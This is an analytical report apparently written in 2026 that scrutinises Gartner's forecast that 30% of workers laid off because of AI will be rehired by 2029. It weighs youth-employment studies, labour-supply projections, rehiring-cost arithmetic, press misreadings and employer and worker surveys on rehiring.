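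Young workers have fallen behind in these industries before, without generative AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) examined the industries most exposed to AI today around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Young workers' employment in these industries fell by about 16% around the first recession, 18% around the second and 16% in the recent period, relative to that of older workers and to other industries. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in the recessions, but their employment now seems to have held up. Meng and Chen also found a relative decline of about 12% in a national household survey that runs to September 2026, but this shrank to a statistically uncertain 2% when they gave equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month.

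If industries exposed to AI simply cut junior hiring whenever business looks uncertain, that hiring could start to recover once confidence returns, and the shortage in 2029 would be milder.

Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't should help separate AI's effects from those of the wider economy, but two such studies have conflicting results. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that American firms adopting AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official employment records. They ruled out effects on average earnings and hours larger than 2%. Young workers' employment had also fallen in Danish occupations exposed to AI, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did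 not account for the decline.

The American study used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures who uses the tools, though firms that advertise for AI skills may also be the ones making the deepest changes. The Danish records end in December 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The Danish comparison would also miss an employer that had no chatbot yet but had stopped hiring juniors because it expected to need fewer of them.

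Many studies that find no effect of AI on employment are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that American workers report saving only 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours with AI. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, total employment would have fallen by only about that much. Neither of the two main comparisons that Meng and Chen re-ran was precise enough to rule out a fall of that size.

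The OECD is more sceptical about AI's role. Its *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) reports that young people's difficulties in finding work began before the rise of large language models. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has risen among young Americans with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. These findings are good reasons to doubt that AI explains most youth unemployment, but weaker reasons to doubt that it reduces junior hiring in particular occupations, such as customer service.

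AI is probably one cause of the decline, because the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked and is largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI mostly to assist their own work.

Whatever the cause, the timing fits Gartner's forecast. Workers who were 22 to 25 in mid-2026 will be 25 to 28 in mid-2029, when many would normally be ready for more responsibility. Suppose an insurer that would usually have 100 claims handlers in their early twenties has 81. If they leave at the usual rate, it will have 19% fewer people to promote in 2029. It could recruit from rivals, but many of them would have the same gap. Experienced handlers who had lost their jobs to AI would then appeal to every insurer, not just their former employers. Those who joined a rival instead of returning to their former employer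 would not count towards Gartner's 30%.

### Institutional knowledge

Gartner gives no measure of what an employer loses when experienced staff leave. This loss is hard to measure because people don't leave at random. A department that performs badly after losing experienced staff may have lost them because it was already in trouble.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the payroll study's results by distinguishing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice and from mentors. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. One would expect this pattern if AI were good at applying written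 knowledge and worse at everything else.

The pattern suggests that employers still value experience, but they can recruit people with tacit knowledge from competitors. A veteran claims handler who can recognise a staged car accident, for example, is useful to any insurer. Only the loss of institutional knowledge, such as which garages have overcharged a particular insurer, favours rehiring a former employee.

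The two losses Gartner describes, to the talent pipeline and to institutional knowledge, also tend to come from different layoffs. Laying off junior staff damages the pipeline but removes little institutional knowledge, since they have had less time to acquire it. Laying off veterans does the opposite. In Gartner's June interview, Jan Bansch said the AI-related reductions fell particularly on early-career roles. If so, a newcomer could quickly learn most of what many of the workers in Gartner's 30% know about their old employer.

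A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. Among the Danish chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools, about 17% had taken on entirely new tasks by late 2024, such as checking AI's work or writing rules for its use. About 85% of all users put the time they saved into other tasks. A claims handler who returned after three years might remember exceptions to procedures that the insurer had since replaced. Institutional knowledge is therefore a better reason to rehire someone after six months than after three years. Employers that realise their mistake only in 2029 may prefer someone who already knows the new tools.

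Gartner's own survey of returns on AI showed no sign of heavy losses among companies that had cut staff. Ford's account of missed defects remains one of the few public examples of a company saying what its AI could not do without experienced people.

### Labour supply

Gartner's phrase "labor force growth flat or declining worldwide" is wrong if it means that the world's workforce has stopped growing. In *Employment and Social Trends 2026*, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, expects global employment to grow by 1.0% in 2026 and the unemployment rate to stay at 4.9%, or about 186 million people. If the unemployment rate doesn't change, the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) grows as fast as employment. These figures therefore imply that a labour force of about 3.8 billion will grow by roughly 38 million people in 2026.

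The claim fits rich countries much better. The ILO expects employment to shrink by 0.1% in high-income countries, mainly because of ageing populations. It expects growth of 0.5% in upper-middle-income countries, 1.8% in lower-middle-income countries and 3.1% in low-income countries, according to eTrade for all. An American insurer can't easily fill a local job with a young worker in a low-income country, but it may be able to send the work there.

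Descriptions of the same ILO report differ on whether rich countries' labour forces are shrinking or only growing more slowly. eTrade for all says ageing is slowing labour force growth, while a page from the bookseller TSO Shop, *Employment and Social Trends 2026*, refers to "shrinking labour forces".

OECD (2026) expects employment across its member countries to grow by 0.3% in 2026 and 0.6% in 2027. Its forecast is higher than the ILO's, possibly because the OECD made it later and has some middle-income members, such as Mexico and Colombia.

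The shrinkage Gartner has in mind will come slowly in most places. Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025) project that the number of people aged 20 to 64 in OECD countries will fall by 8% between 2023 and 2060. At an even pace, that is about 0.2% a year, or less than 1% between 2026 and 2029. The projected fall in South Korea is 46%, or about 5% every three years at an even pace, while Australia and Canada can expect growth.

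More of the people in this age range are also working or looking for work. According to OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026), labour force participation reached a record 76.7% in early 2026. It rose by only 0.1 percentage points in a year, half as much as the year before. Prime-age and older workers accounted for all of the increase over the previous two years. Employers may therefore have more experienced people to choose from than the population figures suggest.

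The number of vacancies per unemployed person is a better guide to competition for staff. By early 2026 it had risen over the previous year in only five of the 27 countries with OECD figures. In most of the 27 it was close to or below its level before the pandemic, though still higher than during most of the previous decade. Employers therefore found recruiting easier in 2026 than just after the pandemic, but harder than in the early 2010s. The OECD expects ageing to make workers scarcer in the long run, which supports the direction of Gartner's forecast but not any particular date.

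The US workforce is expected to keep growing, but more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million jobs, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. The projections can't be used to tell whether there will be a general shortage of workers, because the bureau assumes that supply and demand will balance.

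Scarcity will probably vary a great deal by occupation. The bureau expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3%. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, partly because of AI, and sales jobs to fall by 1.4%. The bureau assumes that technology will improve at about its historical pace, so the losses in office work could easily be larger. An employer that wants to rehire data scientists may well face the competition Gartner describes, but one that wants to rehire clerks will be recruiting in a shrinking occupation, where other dismissed clerks will probably be looking for work.

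### What rehiring costs

Employers seem to take the cost of rehiring seriously. When business weakens, firms sometimes keep staff they don't need, which economists call labour hoarding. The OECD measures this as the share of firms that expect their output to fall but don't expect to cut jobs. This share reached record levels in the European Union between 2020 and early 2023. Government job-support schemes encouraged hoarding at first. Later, labour shortages made firms expect that replacing people would be expensive, and high profits helped them afford to keep staff.

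Labour hoarding has since declined as shortages have eased, but it remains above pre-pandemic levels in two thirds of the 20 EU countries the OECD examined. The OECD thinks that ageing, a mismatch between workers' skills and those AI requires, and a preference for shorter hours could make rehiring more expensive again. This supports Gartner's view of where costs are heading. But labour hoarding reflects what firms expect rehiring to cost, and the firms that made AI layoffs may not have considered that cost because they didn't expect to need anyone back.

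Wage data offer less support for Gartner's reasoning. If employers were competing hard for workers in jobs exposed to AI, pay in those jobs should be rising faster than elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted headcount rather than base pay. Tucker found that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in others. Neither study followed people who returned to a former employer, and a few indispensable veterans could command much higher pay without changing the averages.

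Gartner's most striking cost figure is for AI-related roles, which Bansch said in the June interview pay up to three or four times what the average worker earns. A company that dismissed clerks and then hired machine-learning engineers would face such costs, but it would be paying for new skills, not rehiring the workers it laid off. A clerk who returns to check an AI system's output probably won't earn an engineer's salary.

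Forrester, by contrast, expects jobs to return offshore or at lower wages. Stan concludes that the worker then bears the cost of correcting the employer's mistake. Gartner and Forrester could both be right, even about the same worker, because Gartner's argument concerns recruitment, training and onboarding, while Forrester's concerns wages. Suppose a claims handler who earned $80,000 is rehired at $70,000, and the insurer spends $40,000 on recruitment and training. The handler costs $110,000 in the first year, over a third more than before, and the insurer needs four years at the lower salary to recover the $40,000.

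Rehiring is most likely to cost more when the employer needs a particular person quickly and that person already has another job. It can also cost more when licensing rules or local customers tie the work to one place. Employers are more likely to pay less when they can wait, when people elsewhere can do the work, or when many similar workers are unemployed. Junior staff have little bargaining power for now because few employers are hiring them.

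An employer could easily rehire some workers at higher pay and move other jobs abroad for less. Suppose an insurer fills 30 posts that used to pay $80,000 each. It rehires five senior claims handlers at $120,000 each and gives the other 25 posts to workers abroad at $30,000 each. Its wage bill falls by 44%, from $2.4 million to $1.35 million, even though the returning handlers earn 50% more. Only those five would count towards Gartner's forecast, while all 30 would count towards Forrester's.

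### What a 30% rehire rate does to the savings

As the calculation for Block showed, a firm can still save money if it refills 30% of the jobs at a higher cost. Suppose a firm dismisses 100 workers who earn $80,000 each, saving $8 million a year. After two years it rehires 30 of them at $100,000 each and spends $40,000 per person on recruiting and training, a one-time cost of $1.2 million. The rehired workers earn $3 million a year in total, so the firm's payroll is still $5 million a year below its original level. Over five years, two before the rehiring and three after, the firm saves $29.8 million.

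The saving is hard to eliminate through pay alone. To use up the $8 million a year, the firm would have to pay the 30 returning workers about $267,000 each, more than three times their old salary, or rehire 80 people at $100,000 each.

Three other costs could matter more: severance, AI spending and lost output. Lost output includes work left undone, mistakes made by AI and customers who leave because of bad service. It is simplest to count it as lost profit. The table compares the firm's position after five years with its position had it kept all 100 workers and bought no AI. It leaves out taxes, benefits and interest.

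| Severance per worker | AI spending | Lost profit | Result after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $29.8 million gain |
| Six months' pay | $2 million a year | None | $15.8 million gain |
| Six months' pay | $2 million a year | $4 million a year until the rehiring | $7.8 million gain |
| One year's pay | $2 million a year | $4 million a year until the rehiring | $3.8 million gain |
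| Six months' pay | $4 million a year | $4 million a year until the rehiring | $2.2 million loss |
| Six months' pay | $2 million a year | $4 million a year for all five years | $4.2 million loss |

In every row, the firm rehires 30% of the workers it laid off, at higher cost, but the result ranges from a large gain to a loss. Doubling the severance adds a one-time cost of $4 million, while doubling the AI spending adds $10 million over the five years. Lost profit that continues after the rehiring costs a further $12 million. The rehire rate alone therefore isn't enough to tell which row the firm is in.

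Rehiring can make the layoffs more profitable. In the third row, the 30 returning workers cost $10.2 million over three years, including recruitment and training, and prevent $12 million in lost profit. If the firm had rehired nobody and kept losing $4 million a year, it would have gained $6 million instead of $7.8 million.

The same firm would have gained more by dismissing only 70 workers, if it had known from the start which 30 it would need. It would have saved $28 million in wages over five years, paid $2.8 million in severance and $10 million for AI, and avoided the lost profit. Its gain would have been $15.2 million, nearly twice what it made by dismissing all 100. Gartner's warning about cutting too deeply could therefore be correct even for a firm whose layoffs made money, provided its executives could have known which 30 people to keep.

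## Press coverage and Gartner's October restatement

Most news coverage of Gartner's forecast did not address whether rehiring cancels the savings. Reporters mainly repeated the press release, often with small wording changes that changed the forecast's meaning. In late October, Gartner reworded the forecast and gave a new reason for the same 30% figure.

### How outlets worded the forecast

*30% of AI-displaced workers may need to be rehired by 2029* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), in The New Indian Express, and *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026), in Human Resources Director, summarised Gartner's release on 9 September, the day it came out. The next day, *A third of employees laid off due to AI* (Gibson, 2026), on the South African site IT-Online, reproduced most of the release almost word for word.

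The technology site TechRadar published two articles. *Gartner thinks these four trends will shape the future of work* covered all four shifts, and Cawley (2026), in *A costly mistake?*, put rehiring in the headline on 14 September. Woollacott (2026) wrote about the forecast for ITPro in *Replacing workers with AI?* on 2 November, after Gartner had restated it. Future publishes both TechRadar and ITPro, so three of these six articles come from one company.

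| Article | Gartner's wording | The article's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dhruvaraj, The New Indian Express | "will need to be rehired" | "may need to be rehired" |
| Tilo, Human Resources Director | "30% of employees laid off" | "Employees who are laid off" (opening sentence) |
| Gibson, IT-Online | "30%" | "A third" (headline) |
| TechRadar | "by 2029"; "often at a significantly higher cost" | "by as soon as 2029"; "potentially at a higher cost to their future employers" |
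| Cawley, TechRadar | "30%"; "laid off"; "by 2029" | "a third"; "fired"; "in the next few years" |
| Woollacott, ITPro | "often at a higher cost" (October release) | "at a far higher cost" |

Rounding 30% up to a third, or to "one in three" as TechRadar's first article did, is the least harmful change to the forecast. Applied to Challenger's count of American layoffs attributed to AI since 2023, it raises the number of workers who would need to be rehired from roughly 64,000 to about 71,000. Gartner gave no margin of error that would rule out the higher figure.

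Tilo's opening sentence is even less accurate. It omits the 30%, which makes it a prediction that employers will need to rehire everyone they lay off because they adopted AI. The second sentence gives the correct share, but some readers will have stopped reading after the first.

With "may," Dhruvaraj states the forecast more cautiously than Gartner did. The thin evidence justifies the caution, but the word also makes the forecast impossible to disprove, since 30% of the workers "may" need to be rehired even if employers take back only 2%. The article's first sentence describes companies that "could end up rehiring" 30% of the employees they cut. That means actual rehiring by the same companies, while Gartner left open both whether the workers would be rehired and by whom.

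TechRadar's "as soon as 2029" turns Gartner's deadline into the earliest likely date. A low count of rehired workers in 2029 would show that Gartner's forecast was wrong, but under TechRadar's wording the rehiring could still come in 2031. Cawley's "in the next few years" has no clear deadline.

TechRadar's phrase "future employers" could change the forecast's meaning the most. If one insurer dismisses a claims handler and another hires them, the second insurer is a future employer but has not rehired anyone. Most people who lose a job eventually find another, so a forecast that 30% of laid-off workers will have a job with any employer by 2029 would be surprisingly gloomy. TechRadar probably meant the companies that dismissed the workers, because it compares the cost of rehiring workers with the cost of keeping them.

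TechRadar also added that comparison, since Gartner's September release did not say what the cost would be higher than. The comparison is easy to misread. If an insurer dismissed a claims handler who earned $80,000 a year, then rehired the same person two years later at $100,000 and spent $40,000 on recruitment and training, it would take another six years before keeping the handler would have been cheaper, leaving aside severance and any harm done in the meantime.

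Woollacott's headline drops "often", which turns a claim about many rehires into one about all of them. "Far higher" is close to Gartner's September wording, but the article covers the October release, in which Gartner wrote only "higher". Cawley's "fired" matters less. To many American readers it suggests dismissal for poor work or misconduct, but British writers often use it for any dismissal.

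### What reporters added and what they left out

Outlets' descriptions of the source of the 30% are probably more misleading than any change to the forecast itself, because a reader would reasonably assume from them that the figure came from measurements. TechRadar called the source a "study", and Woollacott's subheading refers to "new research". *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026), an article on the October release, begins with "Experts are saying", although the forecast comes from one firm.

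Tilo's October article also has the subheading "New forecast", although Tilo had reported the same percentage and deadline for the same publication seven weeks earlier. Someone who read both articles could easily think they described two separate forecasts that agreed.

The articles by Dhruvaraj, Tilo and Gibson and TechRadar's piece on the four trends don't explain how Gartner arrived at 30%, mention asking, or quote an outside expert on whether the figure is plausible. Computerworld, however, did interview Paulman.

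Tilo's October article is the only one of these that quotes anyone from outside Gartner. It quotes Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at the assessment firm SHL, who says that companies that automate a role too early end up "rehiring the same experts they just let go of". This supports Gartner's general warning, but Beaumont does not comment on the 30%. She blames the problem on employers having no objective measure of what their staff can do, and SHL sells such measures.

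Tilo added useful context to the September release by quoting Challenger's total of 116,175 AI-attributed cuts for the year so far. That total includes workers whom AI never replaced, so 30% of it, or about 35,000, is not a sound estimate of how many people employers will rehire.

The speed of the coverage may explain some of these gaps. A reporter with a few hours to summarise a release can do little about a missing method, but noting its absence would have helped.

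### The October release

On 28 October, the last day of its human resources conference in Florida, Gartner repeated the 30% figure in another release, this time for CHROs. In the headline, Gartner predicts that the workers "Will Be Rehired by 2029 if Organizations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning". In the first sentence, Gartner omits that condition and says that 30% of employees "who were terminated and replaced by AI will be rehired", because organisations are struggling to match staffing decisions to changing business needs.

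Two of the changes since September make the forecast easier to test. Gartner now says employers "will" rehire the workers, whereas in September it said they would "need to". It also now expects the cost to be "higher" instead of "significantly higher", which is easier to meet and leaves less room for argument about what counts as significant.

Gartner's explanation changed too. In September it argued that layoffs deprive organisations of talent and knowledge that are expensive to replace in a tight labour market. In the October release, Caitlyn McDonough, an analyst in Gartner's human resources practice, says instead that many organisations make AI and workforce decisions "in the wrong order", choosing how many people to dismiss before they know what the work will require. The release does not mention the labour market.

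The two explanations are compatible, since an employer could plan badly and also face a tight labour market. But if Gartner had calculated the 30% from assumptions about labour supply, it would probably have mentioned labour supply both times. Gartner has now used the same number in a June article on hidden costs (as "up to 30%"), a September argument about scarce talent and an October argument about planning. The number looks more like a fixed estimate that each team at Gartner adds to its own advice.

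### The condition in the headline

The headline of Gartner's October release is harder to prove wrong than its first sentence because the headline is conditional. If employers have rehired only 10% of the workers by 2029, the first sentence will have been wrong, but Gartner could still defend the headline by arguing that organisations had improved their planning, perhaps because they took its advice. The headline would be wrong only if planning stayed bad and few workers returned, and Gartner does not say what counts as an overhaul of planning or how many organisations would have to carry one out.

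Gartner reports that 19% of organisations plan their workforces effectively, which helps to show how far the two versions could diverge. If these organisations account for 19% of the layoffs and never need to rehire anyone, the others would have to rehire about 37% of the people they laid off for the overall rate to be 30%. If the share of effective planners then doubled to 38% and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall to 23%. The forecast in the first sentence would be seven percentage points too high, but Gartner could still present the result as evidence for the headline.

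A forecast of what will happen unless employers overhaul their planning can be an honest and useful warning, even if the forecaster hopes it won't come true. It would be more useful with a second figure for employers that do overhaul their planning. Gartner gives no rehiring rate for those employers, so readers cannot tell how much of the 30% it thinks better planning would prevent.

The condition may make little difference, so the headline and the first sentence may amount to nearly the same forecast. Few large organisations seem likely to overhaul their planning in time to change the overall rate by 2029, and many of the layoffs have already happened.

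Most of the coverage also omits the condition. Tilo's October article leaves it out. *Strategic workforce planning in the AI era* (Gibson, 2026), published on IT-Online, reprints the release almost in full but replaces Gartner's headline, the only place where the "if" appeared. Woollacott's headline also omits it, although the subheading blames poor workforce planning. Most readers will therefore remember the forecast as unconditional.

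### The survey of 297 heads of human resources

Unlike the September release, the October release includes a survey, which Gartner conducted with 297 CHROs in July 2026. According to Gartner, only 19% of organisations (about 56 of the 297) had planning practices that effectively helped leaders understand how work is changing, allow for the impact of AI, and adjust their talent strategies to fit business goals. Even if the CHROs were a random sample, which is unlikely, the true share could be from about 15% to 23%.

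Gartner adds that organisations with effective planning were 1.4 times more likely to exceed their revenue goals and 1.5 times more likely to exceed their cost goals. ("Exceeding" a cost goal presumably means spending less than planned, though it could also mean the opposite.)

How much these ratios matter depends on what share of the other organisations exceeded their goals, which the release does not report. If 40% of the others beat their revenue goals, then 56% of the effective planners did, and a gap of 16 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If only 20% of the others did, then 28% of the effective planners did. Among 56 organisations, that 8-point gap amounts to four or five companies, which could easily be due to chance.

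Even a real difference wouldn't show that planning caused the better results, because a well-managed company may both plan well and sell well. The survey also relies on CHROs to judge planning they are partly responsible for, and they are more likely to think the planning worked if their company has just had a good year. However, only 19% of them described effective practices, which suggests that most weren't overrating their own work.

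None of the published results concerns rehiring. The survey could have asked each organisation how many workers it had laid off because of AI and how many it had taken back. Checking whether the effective planners took back fewer would have tested the link between planning and rehiring that the headline depends on.

### The five planning phases

Gartner's remedy is a new planning framework with five phases:

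1. Identify which of the workforce's capabilities matter most to the business strategy.
2. Forecast how much work there will be and how much capacity it will require.
3. Assess the future supply of that capacity, from both people and AI.
4. Measure the gaps and compare ways to fill them by cost, risk and speed.
5. Set up a process for deciding which workforce investments to fund first.

According to Gartner, most employers start from their existing jobs, skills and headcount and ask how AI could change them. The new framework starts from the strategy instead. Its second phase is the most relevant to rehiring because employers break work into measurable parts and estimate how much of each part people and AI will do.

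Suppose a retailer has 200 call-centre agents and an AI system that can handle half of the calls. If the retailer looks only at its current headcount, it dismisses 100 agents. But it also plans to open shops in two new countries, which will raise the number of calls by 40%. With AI still handling half, the retailer will need 140 agents, so it must hire 40 more, equal to 40% of the number it dismissed. The AI worked as promised, but the retailer is short of agents because it cut jobs before forecasting the number of calls.

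The same example shows the limits of the method. If the AI system improves and can handle 70% of the calls by the time the shops open, the retailer will need only 84 agents, fewer than the 100 it kept. The right number of layoffs depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and even careful planners can overestimate or underestimate that. Gartner's framework requires employers to state their assumption about AI, which is better than not having one, but they cannot use it to check whether the assumption is correct.

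Gartner gives another reason why planners may overestimate AI's share of the work: "just because AI can do something, doesn't mean it will". It says AI costs keep rising and organisations are concentrating their spending on the areas that matter most to their strategy. An employer might therefore keep people in a job that software could do because the software budget has gone elsewhere. The point is sensible, but Gartner gives no cost figures here. A company's total spending on AI can also rise while each task becomes cheaper, in which case software would replace more people over time.

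Gartner advises CHROs to try the framework on one or two business capabilities before extending it. This is cautious, but it does not quite match the headline's call for an overhaul. A company that follows the advice could reach 2029 with better planning in its call centre and the old methods everywhere else, and Gartner does not say in the release whether it would count that as an overhaul.

The release also advertises Gartner's events. It links to a webinar on workforce planning and promotes the firm's conferences, and the Australian edition, dated 29 October, says below the headline that analysts will discuss the subject in Sydney in November. Gartner markets its framework too, calling the forecasting of future work a "key differentiator". The advice to work out what needs doing before deciding whom to dismiss is good, but Gartner has presented no results from employers that used the framework.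 The ratios of 1.4 and 1.5 apply to organisations whose existing planning seemed effective in July, before Gartner introduced the framework in October.

### A $100 million example

In November, Gartner included the forecast in a list of four workforce risks for 2027. Dion Love, another analyst in Gartner's human resources practice, presented the risks at the Sydney conference, and Gibson (2026) also covered them for IT-Online in *Top enterprise risks set to redefine workforces in 2027*. According to Dynamic Business' *Gartner's 2027 workforce warning*, Gartner estimated that an organisation of 60,000 people could face a cost of close to $100 million if it cut 2% of its workforce and then rehired 30% of those it had cut.

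The example is not evidence for the 30% figure, although Dynamic Business tells readers that "Gartner has the numbers". Gartner assumed that rate and calculated what it would cost. The rate is also a slightly odd choice, because a company with 60,000 employees is a large enterprise, and Paulman reportedly said that Gartner expects such companies to rehire closer to 40%. If so, the example should have used the higher rate.

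The organisation lays off 1,200 people and rehires 360, so the cost works out at about $278,000 per rehire. Dynamic Business gives no breakdown, and rehiring alone is unlikely to cost that much. If each returning worker needs $40,000 of recruitment and training and earns $20,000 a year more than before, the 360 rehires cost an extra $36 million over three years. Six months' severance for all 1,200, at salaries of $80,000, would add $48 million. The total of $84 million would be reasonably close to Gartner's figure of about $100 million, but the organisation would owe the severance even if it rehired no one.

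Whatever the $100 million includes, it is roughly what the organisation saves in wages in one year, since the 1,200 workers had cost it $96 million a year at $80,000 each. Love's main concern is harm that is harder to see. Savings "appear immediately", Love said, while lost capability shows up gradually as slower work, less flexibility and missing knowledge. If so, some employers will not discover that they need people back until close to 2029.

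## Surveys of rehiring published in 2026

Some employers have already found that they cut too many jobs because of AI. In several surveys, about a third of the companies that made such cuts had since refilled some of the jobs. But these surveys count companies or jobs, while Gartner's forecast is about people. The best records of people who went back cover layoffs of every kind, and suggest that large companies rehire about 5% of the employees they lay off.

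### Employers that restored jobs

The American staffing firm Robert Half surveyed US hiring managers at businesses with at least 10 employees. Its *Navigating the AI era* reports that 32% of those whose organisations eliminated positions after adopting AI have since added them back. These managers had hired people to do the same or similar work, according to the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026). The percentage measures how many employers refilled roles, whether or not they rehired the workers they had laid off.

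In June, TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* put the figure at about 29%, from a survey of 2,000 hiring managers. IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* puts it at 32%. Both give 44% for finance, so the two figures probably come from the same survey, or from two rounds of it, and should not count as separate evidence.

Robert Half is inconsistent about what the 32% is a share of. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* says "3 in 10 employers" cut positions for AI and later restored them, which sounds like 30% of all employers. That is hard to believe, because an even larger share would have to have made cuts, and only 20% of customer service leaders in Gartner's survey had reduced staff because of AI. The 32% is more plausible as a share of the employers that made cuts. Robert Half does not say how many did. If a fifth of the 2,000 managers were in that group, the 32% would represent about 128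 managers and have a margin of error of roughly five percentage points.

The managers could give more than one reason for restoring jobs. According to Fortune, 40% said the work required institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, 39% cited managing relationships, 39% cited increased business demand, and 38% cited a greater need for human oversight than they had expected. The first reason supports Gartner's argument, but increased demand does not, since a growing company may need more staff even if its AI works as promised.

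Robert Half got a similar result in Canada, where 34% of employers that had cut jobs during early AI adoption had reinstated the same or very similar ones. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports a sample of 1,365 hiring managers and lists eight reasons for the reversals. The reasons range from burnout among remaining staff to compliance concerns, yet all scored between 33% and 38%. With scores this close, the managers probably didn't distinguish much between the reasons, so the American figure for institutional knowledge deserves some caution too. Deborah Bottineau, a managing director at Robert Half, told HRD that employers often bring these jobs back with a broader scope and more emphasis on using AI. Some of the "reinstated" jobs may therefore be quite different from the old ones.

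The software company Orgvue found that 32% of organisations that cut jobs in expectation of AI savings later rehired staff, according to HRTechEdge. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that Orgvue surveyed 300 American human resources managers in September 2025. Only some of the managers' organisations had made such cuts, so the 32% may represent a few dozen organisations.

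Robert Half and Orgvue report similar figures, so "about a third of employers" is a reasonable working estimate. Both companies have a commercial interest in that result, since Robert Half earns money when employers hire and Orgvue sells workforce-planning software. It is also much easier for a third of employers to restore some jobs than for 30% of all lost jobs to return. If all employers had made equally large cuts, and those that restored jobs brought back half of what they had cut, only about 16% of the jobs would have returned.

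### How many of the jobs came back

In February 2026 Careerminds, which sells outplacement services, surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Just over three quarters said their organisation had laid people off because of technology such as AI. According to Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), 32.7% of the companies with AI-led layoffs had already refilled between 25% and 50% of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half.

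Taking the middle of each range gives a rough estimate that the average company refilled 43% of the roles it had cut. The estimate falls to about 26% if every company was at the bottom of its range (32.7% × 25% + 35.6% × 50%, with the remaining 31.7% refilling nothing) and rises to about 60% if every company was at the top. In June, Gartner forecast that employers would refill "up to 30%" of roles by 2029. If the Careerminds sample was typical, employers had probably passed 30% four months before that forecast.

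The sample was probably not typical. About 68% of the companies in it had refilled at least a quarter of the roles, while only 32% of the employers in Robert Half's survey had restored any. Some of the gap may come from who answered, because a hiring manager may know about only one department, while human resources staff see the whole company. But a difference this large suggests that at least one survey is very inaccurate.

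Some of the Careerminds answers are also odd. All respondents had made layoffs within the past year, yet 2.1% of organisations reportedly waited more than a year before refilling roles. These respondents may have had earlier layoffs in mind or answered carelessly. Careerminds stresses that employers changed course quickly, with 52.1% refilling roles within six months and a further 17.8% within three. But a survey about layoffs from the past 12 months was bound to find mostly quick reversals, because slower ones had not happened yet.

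Careerminds' heading wrongly states that 75% of organisations found that AI redundancies "cost more than they saved". Only 30.9% of respondents said so, while 42.4% broke even and 26.7% reported a net saving.

Even the 30.9% may be too pessimistic, because the costs of a layoff come early and the savings continue for years. Suppose a company dismisses 100 people who each earn $80,000 and pays them six months' severance, which costs $4 million. Six months later it refills 50 of the jobs at the old salary and spends $40,000 per person on recruitment and training, which costs another $2 million. By the end of the first year it has saved $6 million in wages and spent $6 million, so its human resources manager would truthfully report breaking even. After that, the company saves $4 million a year, provided the work doesn't suffer.

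Careerminds has mixed commercial interests in these findings. It sells outplacement services, which employers buy when they lay people off, so evidence that layoffs backfire doesn't help that business. But it also sells a planning product, Workforce Intelligence, which it recommends at the end of the report as a way to avoid such mistakes.

News coverage sometimes reported figures for roles as figures for people. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) wrote that about 36% of the organisations had hired back more than half of the laid-off employees. Careerminds encourages this reading with a heading about companies that "rehire laid-off employees", although the figures below it are for roles.

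### SHL's one in five workers

SHL, which sells tests for job applicants and staff, surveyed workers instead of employers. Its report, *Talent Mobility at Work 2026*, defines "AI rebounding" as employees returning to the same job after AI replaced them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026). The research firm Propeller Insights ran the survey online in June and July 2026, with 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom. Of the American respondents, 19.1% said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back, compared with 13% of the British and 16% overall. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, the figure was 24%.

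Fortune's headline, "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back", is wrong. The 19.1% is a share of all American respondents, as the article itself makes clear, not of those who had lost a job to AI. About 197 Americans and 131 Britons, or 16% of the 2,036 people surveyed, reported being replaced by AI and then asked back. International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) also gives respondents as the base.

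The headline makes SHL's result look like a rehiring rate that can be compared with Gartner's 30%. Calculating that rate would require the number of respondents whom AI had replaced, including those never asked back, and the published results don't include it. Employers would have asked back 79% of the Americans who had lost a job to AI if there were 250 of them, but only 33% if there were 600.

With the correct base, 19.1% is far too high to believe. About 163 million Americans have a job, so it would represent 31 million people. Challenger has counted about 214,000 layoffs attributed to AI since 2023. Even if employers had asked all of those workers back, the 197 found in a sample of 1,029 should have been one or two.

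Challenger's count omits cuts that employers don't announce or don't attribute to AI, but official statistics also make 31 million unlikely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 1.9 million layoffs and discharges of all kinds in March 2026, according to Gallup. At that rate, American employers would need more than 16 months to lay off 31 million people for any reason. The survey's margin of error, which SmarterArticles gives as five percentage points, doesn't explain the gap, because 14% would still be about 23 million people.

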